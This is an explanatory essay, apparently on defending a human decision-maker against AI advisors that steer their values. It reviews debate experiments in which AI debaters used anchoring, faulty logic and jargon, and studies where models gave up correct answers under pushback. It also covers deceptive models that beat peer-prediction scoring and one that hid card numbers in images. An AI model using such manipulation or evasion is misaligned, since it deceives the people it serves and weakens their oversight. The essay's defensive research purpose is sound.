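For each of four stories, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both described the scene, made their case and replied to the other side. The researchers then produced versions in which one side's case and reply used one of four techniques meant to exploit weaknesses in human judgment: anchoring (giving readers an early piece of information that influences how they interpret what follows), faulty logic, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. The side accusing the culprit used the technique in half of these versions, and the other side used it in the rest.

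Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus if they were right. The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If readers would otherwise have split evenly, about 59 in 100 would pick that side. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant individually, so it's unclear which of them worked. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, which might have legitimately persuaded some readers.

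A typical attempt would probably achieve less, because Liu and colleagues first showed every rewritten debate to six AI models and kept only those where at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away. They also told the debaters which technique to use, so the experiment doesn't show how often advisors would write like this unprompted. But a company that wanted to steer trustees could test its advisor's arguments in the same way and keep the ones that worked.

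A debate about future people may also give readers less evidence to judge by than a detective story does. Participants who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent of the time for those who gave other explanations. No physical evidence shows that 35 is a better weight than 70. Liu and colleagues also gave all readers of a given version the same text, whereas an advisor that has talked with the trustee for months could choose whatever persuades that trustee.

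Most people missed the manipulation, as also seems to have happened in the moral conversations that Teng and colleagues studied. When the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, 30 percent of participants correctly identified the manipulated side and 11 percent identified the technique. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or, because the question came after the verdict, people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

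Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Readers were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. In the earlier debates with an AI judge, the second speaker usually had the advantage instead. However, there were only four stories, and the same side went first in every version of each. Some of the gap may therefore come from two of the stories being easier.

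### Mistakes that a debater can look for

Readers' systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because a debater can predict them and plan around them. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, puts biased and context-sensitive judgment first among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the paper's co-author Geoffrey Irving explained how systematic mistakes could break a debate. Irving helped to invent debate and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

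Irving treats debate as a shortcut through a much larger inquiry. In principle, someone could break the trustee's question into thousands of small judgments, such as whether a drowning in 2150 is as bad as a drowning today, and have a person make them all. That would take far too long, so the debaters choose which judgments the person makes. Asking the person again tends to correct random errors, but if the person is systematically wrong about something, it produces the same wrong answer. Irving points out in a related comment that such a bias can make even the full inquiry unsafe.

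The shortcut lets a dishonest debater search for the trustee's errors. Suppose the trustee misjudges only 1 in 100 comparisons, and the mistakes are independent. A debater that can choose among 200 comparisons has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of having at least one that the trustee gets wrong, and can base its argument on that one. The opponent can point out the mistake, but this only helps if the trustee recognizes it.

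Human debaters have done much the same. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, people argued over a text that the judge couldn't read. One of the more common reasons judges chose wrongly was that the dishonest debater had appealed to a judge's false intuition.

An advisor could also find these weak points without meaning to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI systems doing safety research, warns that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Similarly, if readers reward advisors for opening arguments with a striking number, training could make advisors write that way even though nobody wanted to steer anyone.

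Irving proposes a partial remedy in which one debater, Alice, defends a claim and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may overwrite the person's answers to a small share of questions, and Alice has to win anyway. An argument for 70 that depends on a single intuition would fail because Bob would overwrite that answer, but one supported by several different intuitions might survive. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when some argument for her claim holds up despite that share of errors. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic limits on computing power.

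The difficulty is deciding what ε is a share of. People rarely have to judge what they owe to those who will live two centuries from now. So if ε is a share of the questions people normally face, Bob could overwrite every answer about future people, and no argument for giving them any weight would survive. A commenter on the post raised the same worry with a mathematical example. If ε is instead a share of the questions that come up in the debate, Bob has less freedom. But then the method relies on people being right about nearly all the strange questions that trained debaters might lead them to, which is much harder to believe.

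The discussion also raised the problem of measuring ε without true answers to compare people's answers with. One suggestion was to compare them with answers from teams with more expertise and time. That could work for a claim about population growth. But for the weight itself, the nearest equivalent is the trustee's own view after long reflection, which the advisors may be distorting.

Even a reader who correctly judges every question put to them could be misled by what a debate leaves out. AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research assistant is safe. It acknowledges that debate might not catch true but subtly misleading claims or poor framings in the assistant's papers. The advisor that described only cases of harmful short-sightedness was steering the trustee in this way.

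### Adding more readers

Several trustees could read the same debate and vote. This helps when they make different mistakes, and Carro's groups of three gained more from debates than individuals did. But if one technique sways all the trustees a little, a vote makes its effect larger. If each trustee independently has a 58.6 percent chance of choosing the manipulated side in an otherwise even debate, as Liu's estimate implies, a majority vote of three trustees is more likely to choose that side than a single trustee is.

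| Trustees voting | Chance that the manipulated side wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 9 | 70% |
| 101 | 96% |

A majority vote cancels out the influences that pull trustees in different directions, so the small push they share decides the result. This happens on the larger boards even though their members are no more gullible. Averaging several advisors' answers has the same weakness.

AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, leaves open whether pooling several people's ratings would improve the training of AI systems. It lists moral blind spots, limited attention and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error. The members of a board deciding about future people probably share at least one blind spot, since they are all alive now. The agenda also assumes that the quality of an AI's output is knowable in theory, but philosophers disagree about whether that is true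 of the trustee's number.

### Pressure from several advisors

Consulting more advisors can itself increase their influence. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. They presented the same arguments in the same order, whether one agent gave them all or several took turns.

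When three agents disagreed with participants, opinions moved 0.51 points towards the agents' side on a six-point scale. When one agent made the same arguments, opinions moved 0.16 points away from its side. The 0.67-point difference, about 13 percent of the scale's range, came from the number of agents rather than their arguments.

Five agents had no more effect than three, and more people in the five-agent group rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. When the agents agreed with the participant, five made opinions more extreme than three did, but neither group differed significantly from people who talked with one agent. The groups had only about 30 people each, and on one of the two topics the number of agents made no measurable difference. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that three agreeing advisors can steer a person more strongly than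 one, but it shows little about how the effect changes with more advisors.

Song and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pressure. A person may go along with a group to fit in, or may take the group's agreement as evidence that it is right. Participants felt more pressure to fit in when there were several agents. Those agents had names and cartoon faces and shared one chat with the participant, so a trustee who opens five separate conversations would probably feel less of this pressure. Separate conversations don't make agreement less persuasive as evidence, and may make it more so, because the advisors appear to have reached the same answer independently. Song's agents were a single source presented as several. Real advisors are more varied, but Kohli's nine models still counted as only about two independent ones.

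### What a second opinion does to trust

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) studied people who got advice from one AI and then a second opinion. It varied how often the second opinion agreed with the first AI, and whether participants believed the second opinion came from other people or from another AI. The level of agreement changed how much people relied on the first AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. But it had no significant effect on appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

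The supposed source of the second opinion made no significant difference. This is a problem for the trustee, because a colleague's agreement is usually better evidence than another chatbot's.

Checking a wrong answer can also make people more confident in it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and translation into the invented language Lojban. Participants read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the incorrect ones, and the suggestions did not improve overall accuracy.

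Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which people and a chatbot together answered more questions correctly than either did alone. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't, which would raise the score without anyone judging the chatbot's reasoning. This is a poor strategy for the trustee, who is likely to defer on the questions where an advisor has the most room to steer.

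### Agreement that the reader causes

Advisors may also agree because they are all echoing the trustee. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from UNESCO and University College London objected to correct answers that 15 AI models had given to climate questions. All 15 models gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tried something similar in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only one of the three gave way, so the trustee can't assume that every advisor flatters equally. AISI reported in April 2026 that the wording of a request matters too.

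Flattery does more than move the answers. Suppose five advisors would answer 20, 35, 40, 50 and 55 if they knew nothing about the trustee. The trustee mentions leaning towards 80, and each advisor moves halfway there:

new answer = ½ × own answer + ½ × 80

The advisors now answer 50, 57.5, 60, 65 and 67.5. The average has risen from 40 to 60, and the gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, from 35 points to 17.5. The advisors seem to support a high weight and to agree with one another much more than they really do. If the trustee's earlier view was also 80, a record of it wouldn't reveal the problem, because the advisors would only appear to be confirming it.

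The models gave way even on the climate questions, which had correct answers. An advisor can give way on a value question without contradicting a fact, so flattery could easily be worse there.

The trustee can get agreement without any flattery by choosing when to stop asking. Suppose honest advisors' answers again follow a bell curve centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the trustee wants a recommendation of at least 50. A single advisor will give one about 16 percent of the time. If the trustee keeps asking until one does, the chance of success rises to 58 percent with up to five independent advisors and 82 percent with up to ten. The trustee can then truthfully tell the board that an AI system recommended at least 50.

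Judges in the 2023 debates had a similar habit of ending debates too early, which was a central reason for their mistakes. Some ended a debate immediately after changing their minds. A trustee who stops at the first welcome answer also gives an advantage to any advisor that steers in the direction the trustee already likes. If that advisor answers 85 and the other four would answer around 40, the trustee won't see that 85 is unusual because they never collect the other answers.

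### When opposed answers make people more careful

Pressure from numbers and misplaced reassurance both depend on the advisors agreeing, and disagreement can have the opposite effect. A second advisor made readers harder to mislead in the COVID-19 debates and made readers less confident in the debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2026.

Disagreement also made people less certain in a study of medical advice. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes how Penn State researchers gave 135 adults a short therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor who consults an AI for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed with it. When the AI disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty, but also thought the doctor was lazier. A trustee who sees answers of 35 and 70 might likewise conclude that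 the question is hard, or only that one of the advisors is bad.

Greater caution doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people used GPT-3.5 to help them answer difficult questions. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't. But they did no better than if they had accepted all the model's own answers, which were right 75 percent of the time.

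A reader can also be too cautious to learn anything. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) argues that a judge who starts out biased will change their mind only if a debater is persuasive. If an advisor has already moved the trustee to 70 with one-sided examples, the advisor arguing for 35 has to be persuasive enough to move the trustee back.

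## How could the check be made stronger, and how could it be tested?

The trustee can't make the advisors independent, but can control what each one sees and when they read one another's answers. The procedure below relies on that control. There is evidence for several of its steps, but none for the procedure as a whole.

### A procedure for the trustee

1. Before consulting any advisor, write down a weight and the reasons for it. The advisors can't influence this record, so the trustee can compare their answers with it later.
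2. Put the question in neutral words to three to five advisors, in separate new conversations with memory switched off. Don't mention the recorded weight, the reasons for it or the other advisors. This makes flattery and coordination harder.
3. Ask each advisor again in another new conversation, with the scale reversed. An advisor that simply favours high numbers will contradict itself.
4. Save all the answers and compare both the numbers and the reasons. Two advisors can recommend 60 for reasons that would lead to different decisions later.
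5. Only then let the advisors criticise one another. Repeat the exchange with the sides and the speaking order swapped, so that the result doesn't depend on who argues better or has the last word.
6. Wait two weeks and write down a weight again without rereading the advice. If the trustee can't explain why the number changed, that is a reason to go back to the old one.
7. Discuss the question with people who haven't consulted the advisors, and ask them to write down their own numbers first. They may raise something that every advisor left out.

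Reversing the scale can reveal an advisor's habit of choosing high numbers. Suppose an advisor recommends a weight of 65, and the trustee then asks how heavily to discount future people, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (ignore them). A consistent advisor would answer 35, but this one answers 55, which implies a weight of 45. If the habit adds the same amount to both answers, that amount is 10 and the underlying weight is 55. Reversing the scale won't reveal a bias towards future people, because that bias would change the underlying weight itself.

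*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides some support for using only a few advisors. In the study, 348 people predicted facts such as whether a defendant would reoffend, read advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and then predicted again. Small panels made people more accurate than a single advisor did, but larger panels added no further improvement. People relied too much on advisors that agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. The advisors were simple prediction programs, each right 70 percent of the time, so the best number of chatbots for a question about values could be different.

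The trustee should keep the reasons private as well as the number, because an advisor can use a person's own values to argue for the opposite conclusion. For example, an advisor that knew the trustee cared about keeping promises could present a high weight as a way of keeping one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 121 people considered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Each participant saw three advisors tailored to their answers on a values questionnaire and chose which one to ask. The most common choice, at 40 percent, was the advisor that appealed to the participant's preferred value but recommended the option that went against it. Participants may have wanted a challenge, and these choices don't show that the advice changed anyone's mind.

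Collecting answers before any discussion also matters because discussion can change advisors' answers even if none of them is steering. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds. All six models became more likely to accept directly harming one person to help others, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. If mixed groups of advisors shift similarly, a discussion could change the recommended weight without anyone intending it.

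Waiting is a weaker precaution. The effects that Teng's and Lyu's teams measured were still there after two weeks, so the trustee shouldn't expect steering to wear off. Waiting mainly lets the trustee check whether they still understand and accept the reasons for the change.

### Making the advisors differ

The procedure works better if the advisors tend to make different mistakes. Each way of choosing such advisors addresses a different source of shared error, and most have a drawback.

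| What differs | Shared error it might reduce | Evidence | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leanings and gaps from the same web text | One coding model made unusual mistakes in Bradley's study | Weaker general knowledge |
| Developer | Habits from one company's training | Small effects in Kim and colleagues and Kohli | Little, if the models are equally good |
| Language of the question | Leanings from English-language writing | Farid and colleagues found that judgments often changed | Weaker answers in some languages |
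| Value guidance used in training | Leanings from similar rules and ratings | Zhang and colleagues found differences between companies | More honest disagreement, which makes steering harder to spot |
| Opposed briefs | Leaving out one side's arguments | Debate protected readers in the COVID-19 experiment | One-sided answers |

Using advisors trained on different data is probably the most promising way to strengthen the check, but more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so the advisor that differs most from the others may be worse. Different data might not remove every shared habit either. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no reason to prefer any letter, yet the correlation between some models' choices reached 0.35. A shared tendency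 to choose a particular letter may have nothing to do with ethics, but it shows that models can agree for reasons unrelated to the question.

Changing developers may help less than it appears to. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3 percent would have got none (0.75²⁰). Some of the agreement between models was probably justified, because a weak applicant should rank low everywhere.

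Findings differ on whether mixing models improves answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across different models predicted the right answer better than agreement among one model's repeated attempts, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points across seven sets of problems. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain on two-option questions about facts, common sense and the future, even when they pooled 125 answers from five models. One likely reason is that models can make many different mistakes on a mathematics problem, while two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer. Deciding whether to raise or lower a weight is closer to answering a yes-or-no question.

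Giving one model several personas is a weak substitute for using different models. *Why consensus is not verification* (Engelland, 2026) describes two business advisors that run on one model but have different priorities. They reached different conclusions about a company deal, so personas can draw attention to neglected considerations. But *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that a model's criticism of its own answer usually has the same gaps as the answer, because both come from the same training. The paper recommends also varying the training data and the model's basic design.

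Measurements on factual tasks support their argument. Laddha and colleagues gave their best AI judges six personas, including strict, lenient and safety-minded ones, and accuracy varied by no more than 0.55 percent. Asking one model repeatedly with more randomness also has little effect. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0, a model's most common answer changed only 2.9 percent of the time.

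Personas could easily change the number an advisor gives on a value question, which makes them more misleading. Five personas might recommend weights from 20 to 80 and look like a diverse panel, yet all overlook the foundation's promise to fund the clinic.

### When to act and when to hold back

The trustee also needs a rule for acting on the answers. Engelland ends by advising that "when the AI advisors agree, that's your green light", despite warning in the same article that agreement may come from shared blind spots. A safer rule would make agreement necessary but not sufficient. For example, the trustee could change the recorded weight only if four of the five advisors were within 15 points of one another and the reasons still seemed convincing after criticism, a delay and a discussion with colleagues. Otherwise the trustee would keep the old weight or make a small grant the foundation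 could later stop.

This rule favors the existing weight. If earlier advisors had already steered the trustee, it would make their influence harder to undo. It would also stop a single honest advisor from changing the trustee's mind when the others were all wrong.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a mathematical version of holding back. Their algorithm takes in k models, the number of them assumed to be safe, s, and a limit on the number of attempts, R. It doesn't need to know which models are safe, but it must be able to find out how likely each model is to give any particular answer. It then works as follows:

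1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models would give that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the answer with that probability.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

An answer that only one model is likely to give will usually fail the check. Suppose the trustee has five advisors, assumes that three are safe, and sorts their answers into three ranges. The three honest advisors usually recommend a medium weight, while the two steering advisors always recommend a high one.

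| Weight | Chance from each honest advisor | Chance from each steering advisor | Chance of acceptance if proposed | Share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 30% | 0% | 56% | 25% |
| 34–66 | 60% | 0% | 56% | 50% |
| 67–100 | 10% | 100% | 22% | 25% |

Picking an advisor at random would give a high weight 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent among the answers the algorithm accepts. Each attempt has a 40 percent chance of success, so the algorithm abstains 60 percent of the time if it is allowed one attempt (R = 1) and about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵) if it is allowed five (R = 5).

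The guarantee is that

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average chance among the s safest models

This holds for any set of answers someone might consider unsafe, so nobody has to define the set in advance. If high weights count as unsafe in the example, the limit is 10 percent with one attempt and 50 percent with five. More attempts make abstaining less likely but weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee is only useful if at least s of the models are safe. Kalai and colleagues also need most of the models to be safe, and the safe ones to give some of the same answers with reasonable probability, to show that the algorithm won't abstain too often. Two honest advisors will almost never write the same essay, so the algorithm would nearly always reject long answers. It suits short ones, such as a choice between three ranges. Chat apps don't usually display the probability of each answer, but the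 trustee could estimate it by asking each advisor the same question many times.

In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return one of these pictures a third of the time. The algorithm never returned one in 30 requests. It abstained on 37 percent of requests when it had one attempt, and on none when it had four. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped far more than separately trained advisors would.

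Hidden card numbers suit the method because a safe model would almost never produce a particular one by chance. But an honest advisor might often recommend a high weight, so the limit on the risk is much less reassuring for that advice. If all five advisors always recommend a high weight because of a shared bias, the algorithm accepts it at the first attempt. Kalai and colleagues also say their approach doesn't cover harms that build up over several interactions, which is how an advisor might gradually change someone's values.

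*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes an extension that tracks acceptance probabilities to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task. On a value question, this method could wrongly flag an honest advisor with an unusual view.

### Scoring advisors by how well they predict one another

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest answers when nobody knows the correct ones. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. To score advisor A, a separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely advisor B's answer was. The expert then reads A's answer and estimates again. A's score is

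log(probability after reading A's answer) − log(probability before)

If A's answer raises the estimate from 20 to 40 percent, A scores about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 40/20. If the estimate instead falls to 10 percent, A scores about −0.69. The researchers repeat this for every pair of advisors. The idea is that an honest, well-informed answer reveals something about the world, which helps predict other honest answers.

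Qiu and colleagues prove that if the advisors and the expert begin with the same expectations about how everyone's answers are related, no advisor can gain by being the only one to answer dishonestly. Honest answering is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any advisor a higher expected score. If the expectations differ, a weaker version of this result holds for a large enough group whose expectations come from the same population.

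Peer prediction worked well on many factual questions. The researchers trained a model to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores, which restored most of its lost accuracy. A trustee can't retrain a commercial advisor, but its developer could.

The results were much worse in subjects closer to the trustee's question. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' expectations differ more outside the sciences.

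Even if that problem were solved, peer prediction rewards advisors for reporting the answer they arrived at. If similar training has already moved all of them to 65, then 65 is an honest report. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 90 percent chance that advisor B will recommend about 65, and B later does. If advisor A recommends 65, the expert's estimate might rise to 95 percent, and A would score 0.05. If A has escaped the bias and recommends 40, the estimate might fall to 60 percent, and A would score −0.41, so the only unbiased advisor would receive the lowest score.

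Deliberate deception can cause the same problem. In one test with four copies of a model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two copies were deceptive. With a smaller expert model, honest answers sometimes still scored higher against a deceptive majority.

A related rule chooses the answer that is more common than the advisors predicted, in the hope of finding an informed minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried this on a small set of very hard questions with two possible answers, and the rule chose the wrong answer 80 percent of the time. The models they tested were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying the truth.

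### An experiment with planted steering

The most direct test of the whole check would be to secretly instruct some advisors to push people's values in a known direction and see whether readers notice. A search found no published experiment that mixed steered and honest advisors in this way. The shopping study by Salvi and colleagues comes closest, but each participant used only one chatbot, and the choice was about books.

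Their results do show why researchers should measure detection separately from influence. In one version, they warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books as sponsored. People scored an average of 35.1 percent at identifying the promoted books, compared with 17.9 percent without the warning. But 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without the warning, and that difference could be due to chance. A trustee might likewise spot the steering advisor and still be influenced by it.

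A full test could randomly assign people to six groups:

| What participants receive | What the group would show |
|---|---|
| Five ordinary advisors | How often readers accuse an honest advisor |
| Four ordinary advisors and one steered one | How often readers find the steered advisor |
| Five advisors steered in the same direction | How readers respond to a shared bias |
| One steered advisor | How far steering moves people who have no other advisor |
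| Discussion with other people, without AI | How much ordinary discussion changes values |
| No advice, only a second rating | How much answers drift by themselves |

Everyone would write down a weight and their reasons at the start. The groups with several advisors would then follow the rest of the trustee's procedure. Everyone would give a weight again at the end and two weeks later. The researchers would choose at random whether each steered advisor pushed the weight up or down. This would separate steering from ordinary drift, which Teng's experiment couldn't fully do.

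The steered advisors would need only a goal, without instructions about which tactics to use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that points out manipulative tactics to users, cites earlier work in which chatbots with hidden goals but no such instructions steered people towards harmful decisions. The paper measures influence by the change in people's beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants, also counts how often the AI used manipulative cues. Measuring both would show whether steering that changed people's beliefs had left visible signs in the conversation.

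A reader who accuses one of five advisors at random has a 20 percent chance of picking the steered one, so readers using the check have to do better than that. False accusations matter just as much. Suppose one panel in ten contains a steered advisor, and readers correctly name it 60 percent of the time but also accuse an honest advisor in 30 percent of the other panels. Fewer than one accusation in five would then be right.

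In the group whose five advisors all push the same way, comparing the advisors can't reveal the push, so readers will probably make few accusations. The trustee's record and the discussion with colleagues might still limit how far people's values move. To find out, the researchers could have a random half of the group skip those two steps.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose steering moves people by 10 points with a single advisor and by 5 points with the full procedure, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group, or roughly 1,500 in all. Comparing versions of the procedure within a group would take more people.

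Even a successful experiment would show protection only against the steering that the researchers added, not against any bias the ordinary advisors might already share. Advisors that follow a secret instruction may also steer more crudely than ones that learned to steer during training.

The researchers would also have to avoid doing lasting harm, a concern that *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* raises about studies of this kind. They could ask participants about an invented foundation's policy and explain the steering afterwards, though the shopping study suggests that an explanation may not undo much of the effect. People probably care less about an invented foundation than about their own values, so the experiment might make them look easier to steer than they are.
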